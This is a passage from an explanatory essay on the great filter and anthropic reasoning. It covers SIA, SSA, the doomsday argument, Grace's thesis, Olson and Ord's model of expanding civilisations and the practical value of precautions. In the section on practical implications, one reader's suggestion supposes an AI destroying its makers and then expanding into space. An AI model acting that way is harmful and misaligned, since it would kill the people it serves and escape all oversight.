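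SIA is better known for cancelling a different argument for pessimism, the doomsday argument, which relies on the self-sampling assumption (SSA). Suppose 100 billion people have lived so far, and humanity will end with a total of either 200 billion or 200 trillion. A random person has an even chance of being among the first 100 billion if the total is 200 billion, but only a one in 2,000 chance if it is 200 trillion. SSA therefore favours the smaller total by a factor of 1,000. SIA favours the larger total by the same factor, because 1,000 times as many people would exist, and the two effects cancel. This does not weaken the argument for a late filter, because the number of civilisations at our stage does not depend on how many people come later.

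In the thesis *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter*, Grace (2010) compared SIA with SSA and with a third rule, based on how likely it is that anyone would have exactly your experiences. The third rule generally agrees with SIA. SSA's results depend on the reference class, the set of observers from which we treat ourselves as randomly chosen. If the class includes people who have survived the coming dangers, SSA favours a large filter between us and them, as in the doomsday argument. If it includes creatures at earlier stages, SSA favours smaller filters between them and us, which leaves more of the filter ahead of us.

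In *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future filters*, a summary of the thesis, Grace concluded that we should expect more danger ahead whichever anthropic principle is right. This seems too strong for SSA. If the reference class includes only observers at our own stage, our being at this stage is equally likely wherever the filter lies, so SSA gives no reason to change our estimate of its location.

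### Replies to Grace

Hanson accepted Grace's argument in *Very Bad News*, but many people doubt SIA itself. In the standard objection, the "presumptuous philosopher", physicists have two equally good theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. By SIA, a philosopher can tell them that this theory is a trillion times as likely, so they don't need to run the experiment. *Is Many Likelier than Few?* (2001) treats this as a serious problem and concludes that it is too early to accept SIA. But *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* argues that anyone who holds a rival view must accept the doomsday argument and some even stranger conclusions.

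SIA also favours some hypotheses without a late filter, such as Annis's proposal that many civilisations are reaching our stage at about the same time because gamma-ray bursts have become rarer.

Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, calculated the effect of SIA when expanding civilisations leave less room for later observers. Let γ be the rate at which civilisations reach our stage, q the chance that one of them goes on to expand, and v the speed of expansion. As in Kipping's model, SIA weights each combination by the number of observers like us that it leaves room for, which is proportional to

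γ × e^(−γqv³s)

where s depends on the history of the universe. If γ has a wide log-uniform prior, adding up the weights over all its values leaves a total proportional to 1/(qv³). Halving our chance of expanding doubles the weight.

How pessimistic finding alien life should make us depends on our prior for q, the chance of expanding. If every value of q between one in 10,000 and 1 is equally likely at the start, the average chance falls from 50% to 11%. With a log-uniform prior over the same range, it falls from 11% to about 0.09%.

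Olson and Ord show that the adjustment applies to every independent danger that all civilisations face, so we can't assume that a low q reflects only a harmless preference for staying at home. Finding no expanding civilisations would not change the estimate of q, because we would see the same thing if there were many civilisations that rarely expand or a few that often do. Our estimate would return to its original value only if humanity began to expand.

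Olson and Ord also propose a test. Suppose we think maximum speeds of 10% and 90% of light speed are equally likely. Under SIA, we should then be 99.9% sure of the slower speed. If very fast spacecraft prove practical, that would count against SIA and against the extra pessimism about our future. The test is weaker if astronomers could have seen expanding civilisations. By their formula, if our surveys would have detected half of those whose light has reached us, seeing none lowers our confidence in the slower speed from 99.9% to about 63%. Olson and Ord leave open what fraction our surveys would have detected.

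Simulations could reverse Grace's argument. A civilisation that expanded across many galaxies would have enormous computing power, and might simulate people with experiences like ours. If it simulated a million such people for every one who would exist naturally under a late filter, SIA would favour successful expansion over a late filter by a million to one. We would then probably be living in a simulation. That is not obviously more reassuring, since whoever ran it might not simulate our descendants settling the galaxy. Anyone who rejects this conclusion as too strange needs a reason to still accept what SIA implies about the filter.

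### What a late filter would change in practice

Hanson thought that taking the silence as a warning could justify expensive precautions. We might protect ecosystems even if doing so substantially slowed economic growth, take more care with physics experiments that could conceivably destroy the world, and build refuges like Biosphere 2, a sealed habitat in Arizona, where some people might survive a disaster. One reader of Grace's summary also suggested giving more priority to dangers that could be the filter and relatively less to AI, because it might expand into space after destroying its makers.

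*Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox*, an essay on the EA Forum, argues that a late filter should change our priorities less than its probability suggests. The essay treats similar civilisations as making the same decisions for the same reasons. A million civilisations that each have a one in two million chance of expanding would produce half an expansion on average, as would a single civilisation with an even chance. A precaution that raises each civilisation's chance by a tenth adds 0.05 expected expansions in both cases. The late filter makes each civilisation's efforts less effective, but more civilisations are making them. This argument works only for someone who cares about the total amount of future life everywhere, not for someone who mainly wants humanity to survive.

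The essay also estimates that, without us, alien civilisations would eventually settle 64% of the space we would take if we expanded. If we value their civilisations as highly as ours, preventing our extinction is only 36% as valuable as it would be if that space otherwise stayed empty. If their civilisations would do as much harm as ours does good, preventing our extinction is 1.64 times as valuable as in the empty case.

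A more basic objection is that the obvious precautions must already have failed against any filter strong enough to explain the silence. Bostrom sees no reason to think we will be luckier than other species at our stage. If a million civilisations reached that stage, one in a hundred built refuges, and all 10,000 of those still failed, the chance of success with a refuge is probably below 3 in 10,000. A precaution that hardly any other civilisation had tried could still work, but it is hard to know which ones those are.

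Most of the value of ordinary precautions therefore comes from the possibility that there is no severe late filter. Suppose our chance of success is one in a million with a severe late filter and 80% without one, and some precaution would raise the 80% to 90%. When the probability of a severe late filter is one third, the precaution adds 6.7 percentage points to our overall chance. If finding microbes on Mars that originated independently raised that probability to one half, the precaution would add only 5 points. Even if it also made success ten times as likely with a severe filter, that would add less than a thousandth of a percentage point.

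Finding life on Mars might suggest that danger lies ahead of us, but that would not automatically be a reason to spend more on safety. The reason would be stronger if the danger were milder, because precautions could then make a real difference. Ruins might be more useful than microbes, since they could show what had gone wrong. But if many civilisations came before us, some of them probably studied ruins too, so doing so might not protect us.
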